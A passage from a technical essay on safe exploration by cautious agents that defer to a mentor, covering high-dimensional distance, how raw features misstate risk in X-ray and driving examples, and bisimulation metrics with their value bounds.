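However, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the payoffs behind this lower bound as contrived. They stay flat over long distances and then change steeply over short ones, so nearby results are almost no help in finding the best option. For more ordinary payoffs, their zooming algorithm makes the grid finer only where payoffs look high. Its regret depends on the zooming dimension, which measures how many small sets it takes to cover the options that are nearly, but not quite, the best. For example, if the payoff is one minus the distance to the nearest of a few target points, the zooming dimension is zero in a space of any dimension. *Bandits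 and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) also gives a case where the zooming dimension is half the covering dimension.

A cautious agent can't use this algorithm as is, because it finds good regions by trying options and seeing how badly they turn out. The underlying idea may still carry over, since an agent needs fine detail only where the mentor switches from one action to another, and most of the floor on a landing is far from any such boundary.

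Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting closer to the agent's, because their learner moves between states and can't jump to an arbitrary one. They assume that it can recover from any mistake. Their method divides each of n coordinates into m parts, which gives m^n cells, and pools what it learns within each cell. Over T steps, pooling loses about T/m in reward, and learning about all the cells loses about m^n × √T. Setting m to T^(1/(2n+2)) makes the two losses equal, and the total loss, or regret, is then about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

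This is the same exponent as in the mentor algorithm, as Plaut and colleagues point out. Both results are upper limits, so their agreement doesn't show that the exponent is unavoidable. Ortner and Ryabko prove a lower limit of only about √T, which doesn't worsen with the number of coordinates, and they warn that their bounds are not directly comparable with those for bandits. The impossibility theorem in Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper doesn't settle the question either, because its hard case has only one coordinate.

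Exponential growth is therefore unavoidable if the risk is merely Lipschitz and must be known everywhere. An agent that only has to imitate a mentor with a simple policy might be able to ask less often than the table suggests, because none of these results rules out a better algorithm.

### Why distances lose contrast

Distances also become less informative as the number of coordinates grows, because almost all pairs of random points are about equally far apart. The squared distance between two random points in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is the sum of n squared coordinate differences, each with an average of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The sum averages n/6 and has a standard deviation of √(7n/180), so its relative spread is about 1.18/√n. This is 37% for ten coordinates, 12% for 100 and 3.7% for 1,000.

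In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) prove this loss of contrast under much broader conditions. For a fixed number of data points, if the relative variance of their distances to a query point shrinks to zero as coordinates are added, the distance to the farthest point approaches the distance to the nearest. The coordinates may be correlated and have different ranges.

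This happens quickly in their simulations. With a million random points on a line, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. With ten coordinates, it was about ten times as far, and with 20, only four times. Correlating all the coordinates with each other made hardly any difference.

Real data can behave similarly. Beyer and colleagues summarised the colours of about 13,500 images in 256 numbers each, then compressed each summary to 64 numbers. For 15% of queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one. The researchers leave open whether the nearest image was still a meaningful match.

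For a cautious agent, the worst effect is that irrelevant coordinates drown relevant ones. Suppose only one coordinate bears on risk, namely the distance to the top step, scaled from 0 at the edge to 1 at the far wall. The rest describe such things as lamp brightness and wall colour and vary at random between 0 and 1. The robot is at the edge. Its memory holds one state recorded at the edge and another recorded at the far wall. The relevant coordinate adds nothing to the squared distance to the edge state and 1 to the squared distance to the wall state. A normal approximation gives the chance that the edge state is the nearer of the two:

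| Irrelevant coordinates | Chance that the edge state is nearer |
|---|---|
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 65% |
| 999 | 55% |

With 999 irrelevant coordinates, choosing the nearer state is little better than choosing at random. No threshold ε fixes this. A typical stored state is about 12.9 away, and even the nearest of a million would usually be more than 11 away, so with ε at 0.1 the robot treats even similar states as far and asks on every step. If its designer raises ε to 13 to stop the questions, the robot accepts a match from the far wall, where the risk is very different, almost as readily as one from the edge, because crossing the entire landing changes the typical distance only from 12.90 to 12.94.

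Rescaling the coordinates unequally does help, but the designer has to know which coordinate to stretch. If the designer multiplies the relevant coordinate by five, it adds 25 to the squared distance instead of 1, and the edge state is nearer about 99.9% of the time. Giving later coordinates less weight is not enough. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the variance of the ith coordinate is 1/i, and contrast still disappears as the number of coordinates grows, though slowly. For 1,000 such coordinates, the relative spread is about 24%.

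Contrast survives in some high-dimensional data. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, prove the converse of the 1999 theorem, that the relative variance of the distances must shrink to zero wherever contrast vanishes. Beyer and colleagues identify tight clusters as a favourable case, provided that the query falls inside one. This does little to help an agent recognise unfamiliar states, because those fall outside every cluster. For such states, the distances to the different clusters lose contrast in the same way.

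### When states vary in only a few ways

Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful if the data has few independent ways to vary. Beyer and colleagues generated points with up to 100 coordinates, computing each point from two random numbers. The contrast between near and far points was about the same as on a plane, however many coordinates they used.

Many robots' observations are partly like this. A camera on the landing might produce a million numbers per frame, but if the lighting is fixed and nothing else moves, the frame depends only on the robot's position and heading. All possible frames then lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside a million-dimensional space, so their intrinsic dimension is three.

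*k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) shows that a simple method, k-nearest-neighbour regression, benefits from this automatically. The method estimates a quantity such as risk at a new point by averaging the values at the k closest known points. Kpotufe measures dimension by how quickly the amount of data inside a ball grows as the ball expands. If doubling the radius roughly doubles the amount of data, the local dimension is one, and if it quadruples the amount, the dimension is two. The dimension may vary from place to place, but only its value near the new point matters.

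The error has two sources. Averaging over k noisy values leaves a squared error proportional to 1/k. Using neighbours instead of the point itself adds a squared error that depends on the distance to the kth neighbour. With N known points, that distance is about (k/N)^(1/d), where d is the local intrinsic dimension. The best k balances the two errors, and the squared error then shrinks as N^(−2/(2+d)). *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) explains that the procedure doesn't have to estimate d, because the distance to the kth neighbour already depends on it. For an intrinsic dimension of two, Stone's rule of thumb gives about 10,000 samples for an error of 0.1, even if each sample consists of 1,000 numbers.

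Guarantees with explicit constants are more restrictive. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension, but it requires k, the number of neighbours, to be at least 256 times the full number of coordinates, multiplied by some logarithms. With 1,000 coordinates, a million samples and 95% confidence, this requires about 68 million neighbours, far more than there are samples. The condition is probably much stricter than practice requires. The theorem also assumes that the data lies on a smooth surface of limited curvature with no boundary, but a landing is bounded by walls and an edge.

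A low intrinsic dimension should also help the mentor algorithm, since it only has to cover states the agent meets. If those states lie on a d-dimensional surface, the number to cover grows as (1/ε)^d instead of (1/ε)^n. But unlike nearest-neighbour regression, the algorithm doesn't adapt to the lower dimension by itself, because its designer uses n to set the threshold and the rate of random requests in advance. With 1,000 coordinates, a million steps and the published settings, the agent asks for help on more than 99% of steps, even if its states vary in only two ways. A designer who knows this and uses two in place of n gets the 10% rate in the table.

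Intrinsic dimension can be hard to estimate. For an artificial data set with 100 coordinates and a true dimension of two, Beyer and colleagues obtained a reasonable estimate of 1.6. The same technique gave no answer for two real data sets, because dividing each coordinate just once put most of the points in separate cells. They concluded that the data was either inherently high-dimensional or not suited to the technique.

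A low dimension can be misleading. The corners of an n-dimensional cube are isolated points, so their dimension is zero at a fine enough scale. But the distances between them have even less contrast than the distances between points spread evenly through the cube, unless the data includes nearly all 2^n corners.

A more basic limitation is that intrinsic dimension counts every way states vary, including ways that don't affect danger. On a real street, the weather, the shadows and the clothes of passers-by change independently. Each adds to the intrinsic dimension of a robot's camera images, although most don't affect whether the robot is about to fall. Learned encodings are meant to remove irrelevant variation and keep the few coordinates that matter.

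### Recorded examples and random projection

Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, which would reduce the number of questions it asks the mentor. This shifts work from the mentor to whoever collects the data, but leaves the covering number unchanged. In three dimensions, with ε at 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 239 balls, and an afternoon of supervised driving could plausibly supply an example for each. In ten dimensions, it takes billions. Consecutive frames also tend to fall into the same ball, so a long recording may reach far fewer balls than it has frames. Careful drivers rarely approach the top of a staircase, so the gaps are likely to be widest where the robot most needs examples.

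Another way to cut the number of coordinates is random projection, which replaces the original coordinates with a smaller number of random weighted sums of them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that for any N points and any small tolerance δ, some projection to a constant times (log N)/δ² coordinates changes every squared distance between the points by at most a fraction δ. A randomly chosen projection usually works. The required number of coordinates doesn't depend on the original number.

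A standard version of the lemma requires 4 ln N/(δ²/2 − δ³/3) coordinates, or about 11,800 for a million states and a 10% tolerance. Projection could thus shrink an image of three million numbers by a factor of about 250 and make searching the robot's memory much faster. It would not shrink an encoding that already has 1,000 coordinates, and 11,800 is still far too many for the bound on questions. A 10% tolerance is also larger than the 3.7% spread of squared distances among random points with 1,000 coordinates, so even a projection that satisfies the lemma can change which of these points is nearest.

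Random projection preserves the mistakes in the original distances, and it uses no information about risk that could correct them. If lamp brightness and wall colour outweigh the distance to the edge before the projection, they still do so afterwards. Clean glass and open air also stay nearly identical if they were nearly identical in raw pixels.

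## How distance in raw features misstates risk

An encoding with few coordinates can still be bad. Even if the encoding is a single number that is accurate and clearly relevant to danger, a safe state and a dangerous one can have nearly the same value.

### A spot on an X-ray

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses the example of spots on X-rays. Spots of 3.0 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer if their density and location are similar. But if the risk rises abruptly above 3 mm, local generalization may fail when the encoding contains only size.

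As an invented example, suppose the action "send the patient home" has a risk of 0.02 for spots up to 3 mm and 0.30 for larger ones. Spots of 3.0 and 3.1 mm differ in risk by 0.28, so L must be at least 2.8 per millimetre. For spots of 3.0 and 3.01 mm, L must be at least 28. Sizes on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, so no finite L is large enough.

Suppose a diagnostic program uses this encoding and treats a state as familiar if it lies within 0.2 mm of a stored one. Its mentor, a doctor, once sent home a patient with a 3.0 mm spot. When a patient with a 3.1 mm spot arrives and the default learner proposes "send home", the program matches the new case to the earlier one and doesn't ask the doctor.

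Plaut and colleagues reply that a more nuanced encoding would represent the two spots as dissimilar. One such encoding adds a second coordinate, which is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones. The two spots are then about 1.005 apart, so the program asks, and L = 0.28 is enough for every pair of sizes.

If the designers accept an extra risk of 0.01 per error, the familiarity threshold is 0.01/0.28, or about 0.036. If the encoding keeps the original size coordinate, covering sizes from 0 to 30 mm at that spacing could take about 840 stored answers. With the new coordinate alone, two are enough.

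The new coordinate helps only if someone already knows that the threshold is 3 mm. If the designers put it at 3.2 mm by mistake, spots of 3.0 and 3.001 mm get the same second coordinate and stay close together despite their different risks, so there is still no finite L. The new coordinate also moves spots of 3.19 and 3.21 mm far apart, although they are equally dangerous.

A real tumour's risk is unlikely to jump at an exact size, but a steep slope causes almost as much trouble. If the risk climbs evenly from 0.02 to 0.30 between 3.0 and 3.1 mm, L is 2.8 per millimetre. With the same tolerance of 0.01, the program can reuse an answer only for tumours that differ by less than 0.0036 mm, which is too small to see on an X-ray. As in the landing example, the steepest stretch determines L, so this limit applies at every size.

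### Three cars

In driving, danger often depends on how two measurements combine. Suppose a car's encoding consists of the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and the closing speed, which is how fast that gap is shrinking, in metres per second. The action is "hold this speed for one more second, then brake".

| State | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
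| A | 20 m | 2 m/s | 10 s | 0.1 m/s² |
| B | 20 m | 20 m/s | 1 s | 10 m/s² |
| C | 200 m | 20 m/s | 10 s | 1 m/s² |

In state B, the gap closes completely during the one-second delay, and even a driver who braked immediately would have to brake harder than most cars can on a dry road. The drivers in A and C have plenty of time. But the raw distance between A and B is 18, while the distance between A and C is about 181. An agent that relies on these distances applies what it learned in A to B and treats C as unrelated.

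Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, groups the states better. It is 10 seconds for both A and C, and 1 second for B. But using it as the encoding makes A and C identical, even though their risks differ on an icy road. If the tyres can slow the car by only about 1 m/s², A can stop easily but C may not. Time to collision also omits impact speed, and a car has 100 times as much kinetic energy at 20 m/s as at 2 m/s.

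Required braking is the steady deceleration that would just prevent a collision if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. It equals the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. It separates all three states, but it discards how long the driver has to react. A fourth state, D, with a gap of 2 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, has the same required braking as C, 1 m/s². After a one-second delay, C still needs only about 1.1 m/s², while D has already hit the vehicle ahead, though at only 2 m/s.

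Required braking and time to collision together contain the same information as the raw features. Closing speed is twice the product of the two, and the gap is closing speed multiplied by time to collision. But the distances are very different. A and C are now 0.9 apart, A and B about 13.4, and C and D 9. The improvement comes entirely from mechanics that someone worked out in advance.

### What goes wrong, and what would fix it

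Raw distance misstates risk in the X-ray example because of a threshold. Safe and dangerous states are also side by side at the top of a staircase, at the weight limit of a lift and at the freezing point of water on a road. Stretching the whole axis doesn't help, because risk still jumps at the threshold. The encoding needs a break or a local stretch there.

Raw distance misstates risk for the cars because speed and gap interact. A closing speed of 20 m/s is alarming at a gap of 20 m and unremarkable at 200 m, so neither variable determines risk on its own. Reweighting the two coordinates cannot fix this. A and C differ in both coordinates, while A and B differ only in speed, so A is closer to B than to C whatever the weights. The encoding has to combine the variables, as the formula for required braking does.

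Units cause a separate error. With the gap in metres, B is 18 from A and 180 from C, so A is its nearest neighbour. With the gap in kilometres, B is still 18 from A but only 0.18 from C, so C is nearest. Converting every coordinate by the same factor would not have changed which state was nearest. A sensible remedy is to divide each coordinate by the size of change that would matter for safety, but that size can vary from state to state.

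Some raw features vary without affecting danger. Suppose a small camera image shows a black car 20 m ahead as a square of 20 by 20 pixels on a grey background. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the background is 0.5. If the car were white instead, 400 pixels would change by 1, giving a Euclidean distance of 20 between the two images. If the black car were only 10 m ahead, it would fill 40 by 40 pixels, and 1,200 background pixels would change by 0.5, giving a distance of about 17. Changing the car's colour therefore alters the image more, by this measure, than halving the gap. Such variation mostly places similarly dangerous states far apart. When there is a lot of it, it also outweighs the coordinates that matter, as in the example of lamp brightness and wall colour. The designer can remove this variation if they know what is irrelevant.

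A missing variable is the hardest problem because no distance on the observation can fix it. Two cars parked 5 m apart and two cars travelling 5 m apart at 30 m/s have the same gap and the same closing speed, zero. The moving cars will collide if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard a second later. If the agent observes only gap and closing speed, any encoding, including a learned one, places the two situations at distance zero. The agent needs another sensor, such as a speedometer, or a stack of recent observations.

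### Case-based safe exploration

Early methods for cautious learning used raw distances. García and Fernández (2014, first published in 2012) presented one such algorithm, PI-SRL, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. It stores cases, each made up of a state, an action and an estimate of the reward that follows. The agent also has a teacher, an automatic controller that is safe but far from optimal.

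When the agent meets a new state, it computes the straight-line distance to the nearest stored case. The "risk function" is 0 if this distance is below a threshold θ and 1 otherwise, so it measures unfamiliarity rather than the probability of catastrophe. The agent copies the stored action if the state is familiar, and otherwise follows the teacher and stores the result. Once it can imitate the teacher, it tries to improve by adding small random changes to the stored actions, and learns only from attempts that score within about 5% of its best so far.

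The method relies on two assumptions about smoothness. Nearby states should have similar optimal actions, and similar actions in similar states should have similar effects. The first assumption is close to local generalization, but local generalization compares only risks. In the simulated parking task, a car can reach the garage by passing above or below an obstacle. Where the two routes are equally good, a slight shift in position can reverse the optimal steering, which violates the first assumption. Local generalization can still hold there because both routes are safe.

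García and Fernández tested PI-SRL in four simulations: parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter, and running a company in the SIMBA business simulator. They note that straight-line distance is unsuitable for many problems, and they chose tasks where it had already worked. Their results therefore show what a cautious agent can do with a suitable distance, but give little evidence of how often distance in raw features is suitable.

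The distance test helped in the helicopter task. One agent stored everything the teacher did for 100 episodes, 600,000 cases in all, and always copied the nearest case. It crashed continually. García and Fernández attribute this to small copying errors that add up until the helicopter is far from every stored state, where the nearest case doesn't show what to do. PI-SRL, which could store about 50,000 cases, learned to imitate the teacher without crashing.

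Improving on the teacher was riskier. With small random changes, the parking agent had no collisions in 500 trials but improved little. With changes 100 times as large, it earned its highest reward but averaged 78.8 collisions. The helicopter and company agents also avoided failures at the cautious settings and did best at settings that caused some failures. PI-SRL still compared well with other methods. In the helicopter task, for example, the program that had won a 2009 competition earned slightly more reward but crashed considerably more often.

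Even in these favourable tasks, distance may misstate risk. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states while the teacher is in control, which measures how far the system usually moves in one step, not how fast its risk changes. The same θ also applies to coordinates with very different safety margins. For the helicopter, θ was 0.3, and the distance formula adds metres, metres per second and radians per second without weights. It also includes orientation as a quaternion, a way of writing a rotation in which a 30-degree tilt about one axis changes one number from 0 to about 0.26.

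| Quantity | Crash limit | θ as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 20 m | 1.5% |
| Rate of rotation | 12.6 rad/s | 2.4% |
| Velocity | 5 m/s | 6% |
| Orientation | 30 degrees (0.26) | 116% |

If the program used these numbers unscaled, as the formula implies, a helicopter at its maximum tilt would count as familiar whenever a stored case of level flight nearly matched its other coordinates. García and Fernández assume that familiar regions contain no failure states, but a threshold of 0.3 can't ensure this for orientation. The cautious agents may have avoided failure because a badly tilted helicopter soon moves and turns differently from a level one, and because their stored states stayed close to a steady hover.

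The business simulator also mixes units. Its 12 state variables include material costs and economic productivity, and the distance limit θ was 100. A variable that ran from 0 to 1 would add at most 1 to a squared distance whose limit is 10,000, so it would barely affect which states count as familiar.

The state in the parking task also omits a variable that affects risk. It includes the car's two position coordinates and its angle, but not how reliably the steering responds. García and Fernández built the memory with some random error in the steering, then tripled that error. The agent then hit the wall continually, even though it added no random changes of its own. A car with the same position and angle as a stored case still matched it perfectly, but the same action had become more dangerous.

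García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a different weakness. An agent that calls its teacher only after crossing the distance threshold θ may call too late, for instance when a helicopter is already about to crash. They replaced the step from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, so that the chance of following the teacher rises gradually with distance. They also shifted the curve to make the agent call earlier, and used a parameter k to set its steepness.

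With the shifted curve, the agent never failed in the helicopter or business task for k = 1, 3 or 6, and at k = 6 it performed about as well as PI-SRL. At k = 12, where the curve is nearly a step again, failures returned. Without the shift, the helicopter still sometimes crashed because the agent too often treated unfamiliar states as familiar.

The gentler curve gives an agent more warning as it moves away from familiar states, but only if the distance increases with the danger. It would not help a driver who went from A to B if distance were measured in raw features, because B would still be closer to A than C is. García and Fernández list smoothness and a suitable distance among the conditions for using the method, and accept that some environments won't meet them.

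### Similarity to known dangers

PI-SRL calls for help when a state is far from familiar ones. RMS, the algorithm in *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal, 2019), instead estimates the risk of a newly discovered state from its similarity to states the agent already knows to be risky. It applies to discrete scenarios, where states are separate items rather than points on a continuous scale. RMS uses reward shaping, which means it adjusts the agent's rewards to steer it away from danger but leaves the choice of actions to an ordinary learning algorithm.

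Serrano and his co-authors say the method is general as long as similar states have similar risks. That condition matters a great deal in the car example. Suppose a method of this kind uses raw gap and closing speed, and knows that B is dangerous. The harmless state A is 18 away from B. A state with a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 40 m/s is about 28 away, even though, like B, it has a time to collision of one second, and it needs twice as much braking. Knowing that B is dangerous would therefore raise the estimated risk more for A than for this far more dangerous state.

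The two approaches also differ in how they handle a state that is far from every known state. PI-SRL hands control to the teacher. A method that infers danger only from similarity to known dangers provides no evidence that such a state is dangerous, so caution there must have some other basis.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) replaces raw distance with information about consequences. For any two state-action pairs, the agent receives an upper limit on how much the probabilities of their next states differ. It can then learn about a possibly dangerous action by trying a similar one that it knows to be safe.

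The comparison pairs up corresponding next states, which need not be identical. In the building with the same staircase on every floor, "roll forward" leads to different places on the second and seventh floors, but the two places correspond. If the robot falls with a probability of 0.02 on one landing and 0.05 on the other, and otherwise reaches the corresponding spot, then the probabilities of falling and of reaching the spot each differ by 0.03. The total difference is 0.06, and the five floors between the landings add nothing to it. Someone has to give the agent the correspondences and the limits, and a limit that is too low would make an unsafe action look safe.

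### An ideal encoding that requires the answer

In principle, an encoding can avoid all these errors. Suppose an agent has two actions, and each state's encoding lists the risk of each action in that state. The risk of either action can't differ between two states by more than the distance between their encodings, because a straight-line distance is never smaller than the difference in a single coordinate. Risk is therefore smooth with L = 1. Two states are at distance zero only if each action has the same risk in both, so no pair is wrongly near, and differences in paint or wallpaper don't affect the distance.

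The number of coordinates equals the number of actions, even if the agent's camera produces a million numbers per frame. With two actions, all states fit into a square with sides of length 1. At a threshold of 0.1, the term that limits the number of questions about unfamiliar states is only about 200 per action, ignoring constants.

If the mentor always takes the least risky action, local generalization also holds, with a constant of at most 2, by the earlier argument for optimal mentors. It can still fail if the mentor is erratic, like the one who stopped in one state and carelessly advanced in another a millimetre away.

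Building this encoding requires knowing the risk of every action in every state. An agent that knew those risks could pick the safest action without needing a mentor, a memory or a distance. The nearest-neighbour oracle of Plaut and colleagues has the same problem, because it would have to take the 3 mm threshold into account.

An encoding that describes each state only by the risk of the mentor's action there would be easier to learn, because an agent could collect data while the mentor was in control. But it can give the same encoding to two states that need opposite actions, like the landings with drops on opposite sides. If the mentor turns away from the drop on each landing with a risk of 0.01, the encodings match, and an agent that copies the turn from one landing falls on the other. Adding the mentor's action as another coordinate would separate the landings, but the agent can't compute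 that coordinate in a new state without asking the mentor.

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with an earlier method that learns from experience how likely it is to reach a failure state. They point out that this method has to visit failure states repeatedly. In the helicopter task, the earlier method took about 3,000 episodes to learn its risk function and crashed many times in the process. In the business task, it never learned the function because there were too few bankruptcies.

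Approximate risks can still make a useful encoding. If every estimate is within δ of the true risk, two states at distance d have true risks that differ by at most d + 2δ for each action. With δ = 0.05, two states with identical encodings may differ in risk by up to 0.10, and storing more estimates doesn't reduce that gap. Partial knowledge can also come from outside the agent's experience. Whoever chose required braking as a coordinate for the cars needed to know how speed and distance determine whether a car can stop, but not the probability of a crash in any of the four states.

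## Measuring similarity by what happens next

An agent rarely knows the risk of each action, but it can often observe what an action leads to. If the same action has the same immediate cost in two states and leads to similar states afterwards, its risk is similar in both, however different they look. A behavioural distance measures this kind of similarity. The best-known example is the bisimulation metric, which Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced in 2004. It requires only the immediate costs and the probabilities of the next states, whereas the ideal encoding requires knowing the risks in advance.

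### The bisimulation metric

Researchers usually define the metric in terms of reward. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, let P(s, a) be the probabilities of the next states, and let γ again be the weight on the next step. The distance d between s and s′ satisfies

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ × W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

The first part compares immediate rewards. The second compares where the action leads, using the Wasserstein distance W, which Echchahed and Castro describe in terms of transporting one probability distribution to another. If each distribution is sand spread over the possible next states, W is the least work needed to turn one spread into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it travels.

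In the earlier example of two identical landings, rolling forward leads to a fall with probability 0.02 at one and 0.05 at the other, and otherwise to a safe spot. Suppose the two safe spots are at distance 0 from each other, the two falls are also at distance 0, and a fall is at distance 1 from a safe spot. The plan with the least total movement (probability times distance) moves 0.03 of the probability from "safe spot" to "fall" and leaves the rest in place, so W is 0.03. In the analogy method, someone had to tell the agent which next states correspond. Here, finding this plan pairs them up, because it matches states that are close to each other.

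The definition is circular because W depends on the distance being defined. To resolve this, a program starts with a distance of zero between all states and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it. But Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021) estimate in *MICo* that the computation required in practice grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by about 32. The program also needs the true transition probabilities, which agents rarely know.

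Because the formula takes the maximum over actions, two states are close only if every action has similar consequences in both. In 2020, Pablo Samuel Castro proposed a version for a fixed policy π. It replaces the reward and the next-state probabilities of each action with their averages under the policy:

d_π(s, s′) = |r_π(s) − r_π(s′)| + γ × W(P_π(s), P_π(s′)),

where W now uses d_π. This is easier to estimate, because the agent only has to observe what happens when it follows its own policy. The drawback is that d_π contains no information about actions the policy never takes.

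Both versions can ignore irrelevant detail, but the original does so more reliably. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) proves that the original metric assigns a distance of zero to two observations that differ only in noise, meaning variation that affects neither the rewards nor the part of the state that matters. Images of a black car and a white car at the same gap would therefore have a distance of zero. The fixed-policy version guarantees this only if the policy ignores the noise. Even an optimal policy might respond to noise, for example by choosing between two equally good routes according to the colour of the car ahead.

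### The value bound

Let V(s) be the expected total discounted reward from state s under policy π. Values never differ by more than the fixed-policy distance:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d_π(s, s′).

To prove this, let G be the largest amount by which the difference in value between any two states exceeds the distance between them. G is at least zero, because both the difference and the distance are zero when the two states are the same.

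1. V(s) − V(s′) equals the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state.
2. The cheapest transport plan pairs up the next states. Within each pair, the values differ by at most the distance plus G. Averaged over the plan, this is at most W + G.
3. V(s) − V(s′) is therefore at most |r_π(s) − r_π(s′)| + γW + γG, which equals d_π(s, s′) + γG.

Step 3 holds for every pair of states, so G can't exceed γG. Since γ is below 1, G must be zero, which proves the bound. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup proved the matching result for the original metric and the values of an optimal policy.

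If the reward is replaced with a cost that depends only on whether a catastrophe has happened, the value of a state is its expected discounted cost. The bound then means that this expected cost is smooth with L = 1. The smoothness follows from how the distance is defined, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

However, discounted cost isn't quite the same as risk. With γ = 0.9, a certain catastrophe ten steps away counts as 0.35, and one 44 steps away counts as 0.01. If a catastrophe has a total cost of 1, the discounted cost is the probability that it happens before a timer runs out, where the timer has a 10% chance of running out at each step. Raising γ makes the timer last longer, but it also makes the distance harder to calculate.

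The bound on V also applies only to an agent that follows π from the start, but a cautious agent needs to know the risk of each action it might take. The original metric bounds differences in this risk if the agent acts as safely as possible after its first action. The maximum in the formula accounts for the first action, and the value bound accounts for everything after it. If the mentor is optimal in the same sense, local generalization holds with a constant of 2, by the earlier argument. For a fixed policy, one can instead define distances between state-action pairs, as *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations* (2024) does.

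### Three states and two ways to charge for a catastrophe

In a world without randomness, with γ = 0.9, a robot in state A is safe forever. State B leads to a catastrophe after two steps, and state C leads to one after three. Because nothing is random, W is the distance between the two next states, so the total distance is the sum of the discounted differences in cost at each step.

Suppose the designer assigns a penalty of 1 once, at the moment of the catastrophe. A and B then differ only at step two, which has a weight of 0.9², or 0.81. A and C differ only at step three, which has a weight of 0.729. B and C differ at both steps, so their distance is 1.539.

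| Pair | Difference in discounted risk | Distance if the cost is charged once | Distance if the cost persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A and C | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| B and C | 0.081 | 1.539 | 0.081 |

The value bound holds for all three pairs, but B is closer to the safe state, A, than to C, which is almost as dangerous as B. An agent that knew A and B and then encountered C would match it to A. This happens because a wrecked robot incurs no further cost, so the metric assigns a distance of zero between a robot wrecked at the foot of the stairs and one that is safe forever.

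A better design for irreversible harm applies the cost at every step from the catastrophe onwards. It also multiplies the cost by 1 − γ, or 0.1, so that the total is at most 1. B and C now both cost 0.1 at every step from the third onwards and differ only at step two. Their distance is 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.081, while the other two distances stay the same. B and C are closer together only because the cost persists, since the factor of 0.1 just changes the units.

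Persistent costs don't remove every distortion. Suppose state D leads to either catastrophe or permanent safety on the next step, with equal probability, and state E always leads to D. Their discounted risks are 0.45 and 0.405, a difference of only 0.045. But the distance between them is 0.45, because E's next state is D, which is far from both of D's possible next states. D and E are therefore placed too far apart, which is a less dangerous error than placing them too close together.

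### Training an encoder to match the distance

An agent with a camera can't list all its states and calculate exact distances. Researchers instead train a neural network to encode observations so that distances between the encodings approximate a behavioural distance. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced one such method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). Its training loop works roughly as follows:

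1. Draw two observations from the agent's memory, along with the rewards that followed.
2. Encode both and add up the absolute differences between their coordinates.
3. Have a second network predict the next encoding for each, as a bell curve with a mean and a spread.
4. Calculate a target, which is the difference in reward plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the two predictions.
5. Adjust the encoder to shrink the squared gap between the distance in step 2 and the target in step 4.

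DBC's encoder can drop details that affect neither rewards nor later states, such as wallpaper, because it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole image. Some other methods train the encoder to do this, so it has to keep those details.

The value bound doesn't automatically carry over to the trained encoder. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) lists three ways DBC departs from the theory: it uses a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for bell curves, it measures distances between encodings differently in steps 2 and 4, and it relies on a learned model of the environment. Existing proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover this combination.

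Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also prove a limit on the error in value when an agent merges states with similar encodings and its model is imperfect. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is already 18 when the model's predictions are off by 1% of the largest possible distance. Values can differ by at most 10 in this setting, so the limit rules out nothing. It describes the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

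A shorter horizon reduces the effect of model errors. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found that encoders sometimes worked surprisingly well when the metric put less weight on the next step than the agent's discount γ. But the guarantee gets weaker. If that weight is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the value bound gains an extra term of 16, again more than the full range of values. The metric would also give a catastrophe ten steps away a weight of about 0.001 instead of 0.35.

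MICo ("matching under independent couplings") avoids the learned model. Castro and colleagues average the distance between independently drawn next states instead of finding the optimal transport plan. The target is the difference in reward between two recorded steps plus γ times the distance between the two next states the agent observed. This distance also satisfies the value bound for the agent's policy.

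When outcomes are random, however, MICo assigns a state a positive distance from itself. With persistent costs, state D leads to catastrophe or safety with equal probability, so two independent draws from it give opposite outcomes half the time. D's distance from itself is therefore 0.45, the same as its distance from the permanently safe state A. With a threshold ε of 0.1, an agent that returned to D would not identify it as the same state.

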